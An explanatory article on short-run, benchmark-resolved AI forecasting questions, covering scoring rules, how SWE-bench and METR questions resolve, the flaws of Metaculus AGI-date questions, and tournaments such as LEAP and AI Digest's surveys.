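# Short-run, benchmark-resolved questions in AI forecasting

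## What is a benchmark-resolved forecasting question?

AI forecasting means estimating the probability that something will happen in artificial intelligence by a certain date, or giving a range for some future quantity. Its best-known questions are AGI-date questions, which concern the year in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that matches people across most intellectual work, will first exist under some stated definition. Benchmark-resolved questions are narrower and rely on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Forecasters predict what score some system will reach on the benchmark by a given day, or whether any system will pass a given mark by then. Most of these questions are also short-run, meaning that they close within about three years, so forecasters learn fairly soon how well they did. From about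 2020, organizations including the forecasting platform Metaculus, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) and AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, added such questions to the AGI-date questions already in circulation.

### The tests

Forecasters usually predict the state-of-the-art score, which is the highest score any eligible system has reached by the deadline. Because only the highest score counts, one new system can raise it sharply and suddenly.

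Four benchmarks come up often. MATH contains competition problems in secondary-school mathematics. MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, contains multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real programming problems that a system solves by editing existing code. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes FrontierMath as a set of hundreds of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. The record score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 24% in December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model.

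Some questions turn on a measure that is not a percentage of tasks solved. The METR time horizon, from the AI-testing organisation METR, is the length of task, in human expert time, that a system would complete at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled people to do most of its hundred-odd tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the AI system on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results, which has the form

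P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve passes through 0.8.

The figure measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often misread it as the time for which a system can work alone. Systems usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. A system's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are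 unreliable with its current tasks.

### Who forecasts, and how

On a platform such as Metaculus, anyone with an account can answer. Forecasters enter a probability for a yes-or-no question, or a curve that spreads probability over the possible values for a numerical one, and may revise their entries until the question closes. Metaculus combines the entries into an aggregate forecast called the Community Prediction, a median that gives recent entries more weight. If three people enter 80%, 60% and 20% at about the same time, the Community Prediction is 60%, and it would stay at 60% if the person at 20% dropped to 1%. On prediction markets such as Manifold, traders buy and sell shares that pay out if an answer proves right, and the share price serves as the probability.

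A paid tournament awards prize money for forecasts on a batch of questions. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the platform ranks entrants by the sum of the differences between their scores and those of other forecasters on the same questions, then divides the prize pool in proportion to the square of each positive total. Organisers can also base prizes only on the forecasts standing on a set date. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026), which had a $10,000 prize pool, used the forecasts standing on 17 January, although entrants could keep updating theirs all year.

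An expert panel starts with a chosen group of people and puts questions to them. FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys its members monthly. It had 339 experts from industry, academia and policy when Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported its first results in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. To forecast an uncertain quantity, a panellist typically gives a median, a 25th percentile (the value that the truth has a one-in-four chance of falling below) and a 75th percentile. Panellists also explain their reasoning in writing, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

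Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* lists 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters as comparison groups for its experts. A superforecaster is a generalist selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments. Most of the institute's superforecasters finished in the top 2% for a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency; the others earned the label on a public forecasting site, Good Judgment Open. In April and May 2026, the experts and both comparison groups forecast the longest 80% METR time horizon that any system would reach by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for the experts, 3.5 for the superforecasters and 3 for the public.

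### One question from writing to resolution

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* included the question "What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st 2025?" The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering. It also pointed readers to copies of its questions on Manifold and Metaculus, where other forecasters saw the same wording.

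Any Metaculus user can propose a question, and moderators select and edit the proposals. Most of the work goes into the resolution criteria, the rules for which evidence settles the question and how. Under Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, the platform rejects any question that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless the subject is important enough to justify the effort. Benchmarks seem ideal for meeting this limit because someone else runs the test and publishes the score.

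The test was new when AI Digest chose it. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, SWE-bench, for vague instructions and unfair grading, and how OpenAI drew the final 500 from those that passed. Each problem is a bug report or request from an open-source Python project. The system receives the report and the project's code, and edits the code. A grading program then runs tests that the system cannot see. The edited code must pass both the tests that failed before the original human repair and those that already passed. In August 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the problems with the best publicly available set-up that OpenAI tried. By the time the survey opened, the record was 55%.

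Forecasters' entries depended on where they answered. In an early Metaculus snapshot, five forecasters had a combined median of 79.8%, with the middle half of the probability between 74.5% and 85.4%. A student AI safety group at Harvard had its own copy of the question on Metaculus, which was open from 9 to 17 February 2025 and due to resolve on 1 January 2026. Its ten forecasters had a median of 94.2%. Manifold traders bet on ranges, at one point putting 59% on a score between 75% and 85% and 31% on the range just above.

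The criteria, set out in full on the Manifold market *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st*, are much longer than the question. A system could use tools and supporting software, but it could not have a systematic unfair advantage over the human engineers in the comparison, and its computing power for each task could not cost more than a human's wages for the same task. AI Digest could adjust or disqualify a score if evidence showed that contamination (test problems or answers in the system's training data) had substantially raised it. A system also could not make several attempts and have only the best one counted, because a working engineer has no access to the hidden tests needed to identify the best attempt.

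Under that last rule, Binksmith and colleagues did not count the 71.7% that OpenAI reported for o3 while the survey was still open, which they described as the best of five attempts. Yet *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, lists 71.7% as the current score for people who answered after the announcement. Some respondents forecast upwards from 55% and others from about 72%, a large difference for a forecast that had only a year to run.

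A forecaster's result can also depend on which source supplies the score. The programmer Simon Willison published a chart from a "bash only" leaderboard, which uses the same 500 problems, showing Claude 4.5 Opus in first place with 76.8%. AI Digest settled the question at 80.9%. Both figures fall in the same Manifold range, so the difference would not have affected a trader there, but it would have affected a forecaster who had drawn a narrow probability curve around 77%.

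AI Digest was the named authority for the answer. In practice, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the project's researcher Eli Lifland made the resolution decisions and chose the scoring method, so he kept his name off the leaderboard. The survey's aggregate, the median of respondents' medians, was 88%, about seven points too high. On Metaculus, only the platform's administrators can resolve a question. They can also annul a question if its criteria no longer fit the facts, which closes it without an answer and leaves all forecasts unscored.

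### Scoring the answers

For a yes-or-no question the commonest measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who says 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question. Some writers add the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles every figure. Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.108 for its Community Prediction on questions that resolved in 2021.

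The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log score = ln(p) if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it does not

On the log score, higher is better and 0 is perfect. A 70% forecast scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it does not. The log and Brier scores differ most at extreme probabilities. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the log score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it does not, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. For numerical questions, Metaculus takes the logarithm of the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the true value, so a forecaster gains by concentrating probability near the answer and loses heavily by concentrating it elsewhere.

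Both are proper scoring rules: a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what he or she believes. Not every plausible rule has this property. Suppose the score were simply the probability placed on the actual outcome, and consider whether a fair die will land on six. An honest forecaster who says one in six can expect 0.72. One who says 5% can expect 0.80, and so gains by misreporting. With the Brier score, a person who believes the chance is q and states p expects a penalty of

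q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is out of the forecaster's hands. The second is zero only when p equals q.

One resolved question is weak evidence of skill because most of the penalty in that formula comes from the first term, which is chance. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, give the example of telling a well-judged 70% forecast from a poorly judged 60% one. If the true chance is 70%, the better forecaster's expected advantage is 0.01 per question, while the standard deviation of the gap between the two scores is about 0.09. The worse forecaster gets the better score on three questions in ten. Roughly 340 independent questions must resolve before the expected advantage is twice its standard error.

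AI Digest's 2025 survey had five benchmark questions. Numerical answers carry more information than a yes or no, but the five questions were not independent. Epoch AI notes that systems that score higher on one of the benchmarks tend to score higher on the others. A forecaster who expected fast progress would have been right or wrong on several questions at once.

### Forecasts about AI and forecasts by AI

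A separate line of work uses the same platforms and scoring rules to measure how well AI systems forecast. FRI's ForecastBench is a benchmark whose tasks are forecasting questions. According to Epoch AI, the questions come partly from prediction markets and partly from databases on subjects such as economic statistics and armed conflicts. AI systems supply probabilities, and a Brier-based index from 0% to 100% compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters and the public. Metaculus' equivalent is FutureEval, whose tournaments for automated forecasters, or bots, were formerly called AI Benchmarking, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*. Bosse and colleagues also tested AI systems, using 1,499 questions about matters such as court cases, hurricanes and diplomacy over Gaza. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had a score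 of 0.149.

Those results measure how well machines predict world events, not whether anyone, human or machine, foresaw AI progress. The two kinds of work overlap in places, since FutureEval includes some questions about AI and the Astral Codex Ten contest accepts bot accounts. Metaculus leaves bots out of its aggregates by default, so its Community Prediction for a benchmark score is normally a forecast by people.

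## Why were questions about the date of AGI found wanting?

Metaculus' two main questions about the date of AGI both opened in 2020 and were still unresolved in the second half of 2026. Metaculus co-founder Anthony Aguirre, under the username Anthony, posted the easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), on 18 January. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020) followed on 23 August with harder tests. This section calls them the weak question and the strict question. The weak question formally closes on 1 January 2200 and the strict question on 24 December 2199.

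### What a system has to do

Under both sets of criteria, general AI means a single software system that passes four tests. The system must be unified enough to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, say, or to describe what it sees during a video game, so four specialist programs in one package would not qualify. For the weak question it must:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest;
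- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of an SAT, the US college entrance exam, from about 2015 to 2020, using only images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

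For the strict question, whose criteria also govern a copy, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, it must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges have instructions to ask hard questions and unmask the machine;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, when given suitable robot hardware and human-readable instructions;
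- average at least 90% on MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt.

Either question can resolve through a public demonstration, a credible statement from a developer that its system meets the criteria, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts he picks.

Questions about the date of AGI have always had measurable criteria, such as the Winograd, MMLU and APPS benchmarks and the SAT, which works as a benchmark. Unlike a question about next year's SWE-bench score, they require a single system to pass every test, and forecasters have to predict when that will happen.

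### What became of the tests

The Loebner Prize no longer runs. Judges held typed conversations with chatbots and with people, and the silver medal was for the first chatbot they could not tell from a person. No chatbot won it. By the last contest, in 2019, a public vote had replaced the judges and there were no human contestants for comparison. The criterion still applies because its wording covers any test of the same type, but Metaculus' administrators had to decide what counted as the same type. Past judges had asked the chatbots Winograd questions, so the administrators settled on an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges.

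*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the weak question's four tests because it is the only one with an opponent. But according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, in February 2026 credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with passing the Winograd test and GPT-4 with passing the SAT, which left only the Atari game.

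All three passes are open to challenge. GPT-4.5's best-known Turing test result comes from five-minute chats with students and paid online participants, which is an easier test than the one the administrators described. On Winogrande, the harder Winograd set that the criteria give as an example, OpenAI reported about 78% for GPT-3 and 87.5% for GPT-4, both below 90%. GPT-4's SAT mathematics score was easily high enough, but outsiders cannot confirm that its training data contained fewer than ten SAT exams. Specialised programs have explored every room of the Atari game, but with far more than 100 hours of play, and developers of general-purpose systems have little commercial reason to try. A current system might be able to pass all four tests without anyone having checked.

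The strict question has similar gaps. OpenAI reported an MMLU average above 90% in 2024, but the 75% floor for each subject is harder to clear because the answer keys for some subjects contain many errors. Developers have largely moved from APPS to newer programming tests. Somebody would have to organise the two-hour Turing test, and its judges could easily identify the machine by asking for something that commercial systems refuse to do. Assembling the model car requires a robot controlled by the same system that passes the other three tests.

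### Dates that depend on the definition

These criteria can be stricter or looser than the usual idea of AGI. A system that does most office work could fail because nobody had asked it to build a model Ferrari. A system could also pass all four tests but be unable to learn a new job over several months. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* describes a rigid system that meets the strict criteria but cannot develop new capabilities on its own. Traders gave a 76% chance that the strict question would prove too weak, but there were only seven of them.

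People who quote the forecasts tend to leave out the details of the question. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* took its headline date from the weak question, whose criteria include an Atari game and school mathematics. Commentators also disagree about how many forecasters read the criteria and how many answer for AGI as they imagine it. If both groups are large, the median doesn't accurately summarize the forecasts of either.

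By 2026, published dates for AGI ran from the present to the middle of the century. In September Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of the new GPT-6 Astra that he thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median date of 2050 on a question that a panel will resolve. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the question's definition requires a system to outdo the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost.

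Some of this spread comes from who was answering. Metaculus's two questions allow a cleaner comparison because both draw on the same platform's users. In the second half of 2026, Metaculus listed medians of 3 September 2027 for the weak question and 8 November 2030 for the strict one. Replacing one set of four tests with another moved the date by more than three years, so readers learn little from a forecast that gives only a year for "AGI".

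### Years without a score

People who answered the weak AGI question in January 2020 still have no score after almost seven years. AI Digest's respondents had their SWE-bench Verified forecasts scored after about a year. Without scores, forecasters can't tell which of their habits to correct, and readers don't know which forecasters to trust.

Date forecasts can be partly checked in the meantime, because they imply a probability for every earlier date. The Decoder reported that the weak question's median was 2050 in early 2020, October 2042 about two years later, and January 2026 when its article appeared in 2023. That last median implied a 50% chance that a qualifying system would exist by January 2026. Metaculus has recognised no such system, so the implied Brier score is 0.25. A forecaster who had stayed at 2042, and had given a 10% chance of a qualifying system by January 2026, would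 have scored 0.01.

The slower forecast is therefore ahead so far, which is strange given how quickly AI improved in those years. Its lead may have more to do with Atari games and defunct contests than with foresight. Metaculus also calculates no score until a question resolves, and interim checks can only catch forecasts that were too early, because nobody can show that a forecast of 2080 is too late until the system arrives.

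### Rewards too far off to matter

Careful forecasting takes time, and a distant reward does little to compensate forecasters for it. At an interest rate of 5%, a $100 prize due in 30 years is worth about $23 today.

On a real-money prediction market, the delay can also keep a price wrong. Suppose traders put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 30%, and one trader knows it will not arrive by then. In 2026 she can buy a "no" share for 70 cents and collect a dollar 24 years later, a return of about 1.5% a year. A government bond would pay more, so she doesn't buy the share, and the price stays where it is.

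Questions about AGI have a further problem that questions about other remote events lack, because AGI might change what a reward is worth. On Metaculus, 168 forecasters put the chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI at 1%. A forecaster who correctly gave a high probability would not be alive to benefit from the score, so even those who believe extinction is likely have no incentive to say so.

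Distant resolution dates have not kept forecasters away from the AGI questions. The weak question has about 1,800 forecasters and the strict one about 1,900, compared with 755 for a question about the top score before 2027 on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles. The AGI questions have had longer to attract forecasters, however, and these counts don't measure effort, so the complaint about distant resolution is stronger when it concerns effort rather than participation.

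### A record that begins with the fast cases

Date questions also give a misleading early record, because the first to resolve are those where progress was fast. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 AI milestones a 25% chance of arriving within five years and a 50% chance within ten, and these probabilities are exactly right. After five years, about 25 milestones have arrived, all sooner than her ten-year median, so her forecasts look too late on every resolved question. The other 75 questions, which would balance the record, are still unresolved.

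A fixed closing date removes this bias. If the same forecaster had answered "Will this happen within five years?" for 100 different events, all the questions would resolve at the same time, and the review would find that about 25 of the events had happened, as she had said.

Selection cannot explain all the evidence that forecasters underestimate AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less, while the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd's own projections for the end of 2026 were also too slow, and he could check them without waiting for the milestones to arrive because they were for a fixed date. The January 2026 median on the weak question was too early, but this is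 compatible with the other evidence because a forecaster can underestimate AI in general and still expect too much of it on four particular tests.

### What the date questions still offer

The strongest reason to keep AGI-date questions is that they are closer to what governments, employers and people planning a career want to know. A question about a SWE-bench score is easier to resolve but less informative about when machines might do most people's jobs. Metaculus also has questions that build on the arrival of AGI, including one about the share of Americans in work five years afterwards. The median forecast was 39.7%, compared with an actual share of roughly 60% in recent years. Only 28 people made forecasts, which is too few to rely on, but no benchmark question covers anything close to this subject.

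Forecasts can also be informative before they resolve. In 2022, after a run of new research papers, forecasters brought the predicted date on one Metaculus AGI question forward by six years, to 2036. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that the platform's mean estimate of the time until AGI fell from 50 years to five within four years. The review acknowledges problems with the definition, but treats the fall as part of a wider pattern because every group of experts it covers had shortened its estimates.

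Such a long slide suggests that forecasters were slow to take account of new evidence, although a series of real surprises would produce the same pattern. Forecasters who already use all the evidence cannot predict which way they will revise next. Upward and downward revisions to their probability of AGI by 2040, for example, should cancel out on average.

Smaller movements are harder to interpret. Between October 2025 and June 2026, the weak question's median moved later by eight months, to 23 June 2028, while the strict question's moved earlier by four months, to February 2033, according to Metaculus. A general change of mood about AI would have moved both in the same direction, so the difference probably came from the particular tests, perhaps the missing Atari result. By the later 2026 listing, both medians had moved earlier, the weak question's by more than nine months and the strict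 question's by more than two years.

### Earlier attempts at concrete predictions

Some forecasters were making dated, checkable predictions before the Metaculus questions existed. Since 2018, the *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes, has made predictions for the following 12 months and graded them a year later. According to Lee, the 2026 edition graded two of the previous year's ten predictions as true, five as partly true and three as failed. The report's rules require a prediction with several conditions to be graded on all of them, not just the easiest. All the predictions are graded at the same time, so those that resolve quickly are not counted before the others.

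The AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage took a similar approach to general intelligence. They agreed on ten very different tasks for AI to attempt by the end of 2027, and AGI Society notes that they would treat success on eight as strong evidence of generality. Because the tasks have a deadline, the question will be resolved even if AI falls short.

A forecast with a deadline still can't be graded unless it specifies what would count as success. *2025 in AI predictions* records Anthropic's expectation that by late 2026 or early 2027 AI systems would match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. The date is clear, but two people could disagree about whether the same system qualified. Benaich's report now has the same problem. The last of its nine predictions for the coming year is "AGI 2027", with no definition, so the rule about grading every condition can't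 be applied.

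## Who adopted short-run benchmark questions, and how far did the change go?

Metaculus was already running a small series of questions about AI progress when it opened its weak AGI question in January 2020, so the newer kind of question developed alongside the older kind. The series ran in late 2019 and early 2020 on a separate part of the website, where visitors to the main list would not have seen it. The forecasters were a mix of the platform's best performers and AI safety experts. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) counted 34 resolved questions from the series, 23 yes-or-no and 11 numerical.

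### A tournament with three time ranges

Javier Prieto wrote that review for Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a foundation that funds work on the risks of advanced AI. In 2019 the foundation commissioned a larger set of AI forecasts from Metaculus, which became a public tournament called Forecasting AI Progress. It opened on 9 December 2020, less than four months after the strict AGI question. In *Launching the Forecasting AI Progress Tournament* (2020), the organisers called it a proof of concept. They wanted to collect a large dataset of forecasts over many time ranges, use it to find the best ways of combining forecasts, and then map the future of AI.

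Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) describes how $50,000 in prizes was divided. The best forecasters on about 30 short-term questions about "AI benchmarks and other indicators" shared $7,000. Similar rounds of medium-term and long-term questions had prizes of $9,000 and $7,500. Another $20,000 went to the best performers across all three rounds, and $6,500 went to essay writers.

Metaculus wanted to pay the prizes by 2022, so forecasts for dates after about mid-February 2022 could not count towards them. But the organisers told entrants in Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress discussion* that these unrewarded questions "might be the most important to answer". They offered prizes for short-run questions because those would resolve in time, but they seem to have been mainly interested in longer-run ones.

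Turnout for the medium-term round was modest, with 94 players on the leaderboard in Metaculus' *Contests*. Entrants had to answer every question to qualify for a prize, but only 30 players had forecasts counted on 23 or 24 questions, the highest totals on the leaderboard. Forty players had a forecast counted on only one question.

The questions also went to Hypermind, a company that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. Good Ventures' *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament* (2021) records a contract of $121,124 for that part of the work and lists performance and benchmarks as one of four themes, alongside hardware and supercomputing, research trends, and economic and financial impact. According to Prieto, the full set had 111 questions, which looked ahead from six months to more than six years. Some asked for the market value of certain technology companies, or the computing power per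 dollar of the best graphics chip. Others asked how many papers in some branch of machine learning would appear online by a given date.

Prieto doubted that all of these measures had much to do with AI progress. One was the combined computing power of the machines on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers, but those machines mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest have no graphics chips. The number of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast a field is growing. Questions about benchmark scores avoid this problem, since a score at least describes something an AI system did.

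### Four benchmarks, four years

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, relied on benchmarks much more heavily. In *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (Steinhardt, 2021), he describes how his research group commissioned six questions for Hypermind's forecasters. Two were on geopolitical aspects of AI, in practice the computing power that different countries and organisations would use. The other four were each about the record score on one benchmark:

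- MATH, which Steinhardt's own group had released;
- MMLU;
- Something Something v2, a test of recognising actions in short videos;
- adversarial CIFAR-10, in which a system classifies small pictures that someone has altered slightly to fool it.

The contest opened in August 2021 and took entries until the end of September. Forecasters gave a probability distribution for each benchmark's result on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. A single question could therefore produce a result every year, and forecasters could learn from the first before the others were due. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports a prize pool of $5,000 per question, spread over the four years, with larger payouts for the later dates, which partly made up for the longer wait.

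The tests had to leave room for four years of improvement. MATH seemed to leave plenty, because the best system in 2021 scored 6.9%. When the group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond any model's ability.

Hypermind's software limited how widely forecasters could spread their probability on some questions, so a very uncertain forecaster could look more confident than they were. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast of the MATH score in 2026. Samotsvety used a different program that didn't have this limit.

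Metaculus opened a similar question about MMLU, *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022), on 4 July 2022, four days after the first Hypermind forecasts came due. Its last date is 30 June 2025, the same as in Steinhardt's contest. The timing suggests that its writers had his questions in mind.

### Short-run questions as a test of long-run forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) used short-run questions for a different purpose in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). In the tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chance of catastrophes that could end or cripple civilisation, and debated their estimates. They made their last updates on 31 October. Most of the questions that mattered to the organisers would not resolve for decades, so the institute included others that would resolve within a few years.

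When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the short-run questions had resolved. They covered several subjects, including AI, where forecasters predicted the top scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension with long passages. The institute wanted to know whether people who forecast the near future well also had distinctive views about long-term risks.

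The institute built the same idea into LEAP, its expert panel, which began in June 2025 and published its first results on 10 November. Open Philanthropy and the donor Craig Falls funded the research. Murphy and colleagues argue that when experts disagree about the long run, officials can't wait to find out who is right before deciding whom to believe. If the same experts also answer questions that resolve sooner, officials can at least see who has been accurate so far.

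Earlier surveys of AI experts mostly asked about 10, 20 or 50 years ahead when they used fixed dates, and many paid people the same whether or not they were right. LEAP includes both questions that resolved as early as the end of 2025 and questions that run for decades, and part of its members' pay depends on a proper scoring rule. The organisers plan to run it for at least three years and to repeat old questions starting in the second year, which would show how each person's views change.

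The plan assumes that forecasting skill over one or two years is somewhat relevant to skill over twenty. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster and researcher, had questioned this two years before LEAP's first results. His *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) begins its list of difficulties with the imperfect fit between excellent forecasters and long-term questions.

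### AI Digest's yearly survey

At the end of 2024, people who followed AI were debating whether the gains from larger models were drying up and whether AGI would arrive soon. AI Digest started its survey for 2025 during this debate. Binksmith and colleagues wanted to track the main signs of progress through a year they thought might be pivotal.

Epoch AI links the choice of benchmark topics to the outlook of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research, improve very quickly and may escape human control. RE-Bench, for example, consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems that METR wrote to measure how far AI can automate research. Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking contests, and OSWorld tests whether a system can do everyday jobs on a computer. The other two benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath.

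The respondents came mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Three-quarters gave human-level AI a more than 10% chance of turning out extremely badly. The survey's median therefore reflects a fairly young group that was unusually worried about AI, and it may differ from the views of AI researchers as a whole.

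AI Digest repeated the survey for 2026 with the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and took entries until 25 January. Respondents again forecast benchmark scores, company revenues and public opinion. They also forecast uplift, meaning how much AI improves what people can do. The AI Futures Project said it was repeating the survey because its staff had found it useful to write down forecasts and compare them with what happened.

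### How many questions were about benchmarks?

Benchmark scores made up most of the questions only in Steinhardt's contest, where they were four of the six. The AI Digest survey for 2025 had 11 forecasts. Five were about benchmark scores, and four were about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its systems were in areas such as cybersecurity. The last two were about the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the percentage of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem. If the four ratings are counted as one question, the benchmark share rises from 45% to 63%.

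LEAP has a lower share of benchmark questions. The highlighted forecasts from its November–December 2025 survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) summarised in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, included scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems. The others were about hiring of junior staff, company value per employee, tiny companies with enormous valuations, and data-centre capacity. Two other FRI reports have no benchmark questions among their highlights. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers catastrophes, cybercrime, authoritarian government and restrictions on new models, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers health, growth and life satisfaction.

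| Questions | Number counted | About a benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's Hypermind contest, 2021 | 6 | 4 |
| AI Digest survey for 2025 | 11 | 5 |
| LEAP highlights, November–December 2025 | 5 | 1 |
| LEAP highlights, May–June 2026 | 6 | 0 |
| LEAP highlights, June–July 2026 | 5 | 0 |

The LEAP counts are rough because FRI's summaries leave out some of the survey questions. Some rounds also focused more on benchmarks. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast METR time horizons for the end of the year, as well as the year in which a system would first reach eight hours at 80% success. In an earlier round, which FRI published in February 2026, the panel forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment complains that FRI's short summary of the answers left out much of the nuance in the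 full report.

Not all benchmark questions are short-run. LEAP's first survey included a question about the top FrontierMath score by the end of 2030, more than five years away. LEAP's members have also forecast the losses that Americans would report from cybercrime in 2026, a short-run question that doesn't involve a benchmark. Question writers moved towards both nearer dates and benchmark scores, but the move towards nearer dates went further.

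Metaculus' later projects fit this pattern. Its Future of AI series drew on questions that the consultancy Arb Research had collected, and covered topics such as new frontier models, companies' safety teams and the European Union's AI Act. In *Long list of AI questions*, Arb recommended that Open Philanthropy feed the questions into forecasting and research projects, partly to encourage people to build better models of how AI was developing. Arb also warned that the line between questions fit for a tournament and those that would take too much effort to resolve was fairly arbitrary. A site with strict rules, such as Metaculus, could use fewer of the questions than Manifold.

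*Metaculus launches round 2 of the Chinese AI Chips Tournament* describes a contest supporting the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation. Its questions included whether a Chinese company would order a large number of chips made in China, and whether a frontier Chinese model would appear before 2027. Metaculus's most prominent AI project of 2025 and 2026, FutureEval, mainly tests how well AI systems forecast, so it adds few questions about AI progress. Metaculus has still kept individual benchmark questions open, including the one on ARC-AGI-2.

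Other platforms asked such questions too. INFER, a forecasting site that serves US government decision-makers, ran questions on short-term technological progress, according to Sempere. Good Judgment Open asked *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize artificial general intelligence competition?*, about a contest built around ARC-AGI-2. Forecasters chose among six named companies and "another organization", so the question could resolve even if nobody had a good idea of what the winning score would be. Under the rules, a tie would go to the model that cost less per task.

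### A small circle of funders and forecasters

The change was narrower than it looks from the number of projects, because much of the money came from one funder, Open Philanthropy. Besides the Hypermind contract for the tournament, it recommended a $100,000 contract with Metaculus for work on forecasting machine learning and a further $147,180 contract with Hypermind for forecasts on AI development. It also helped fund LEAP.

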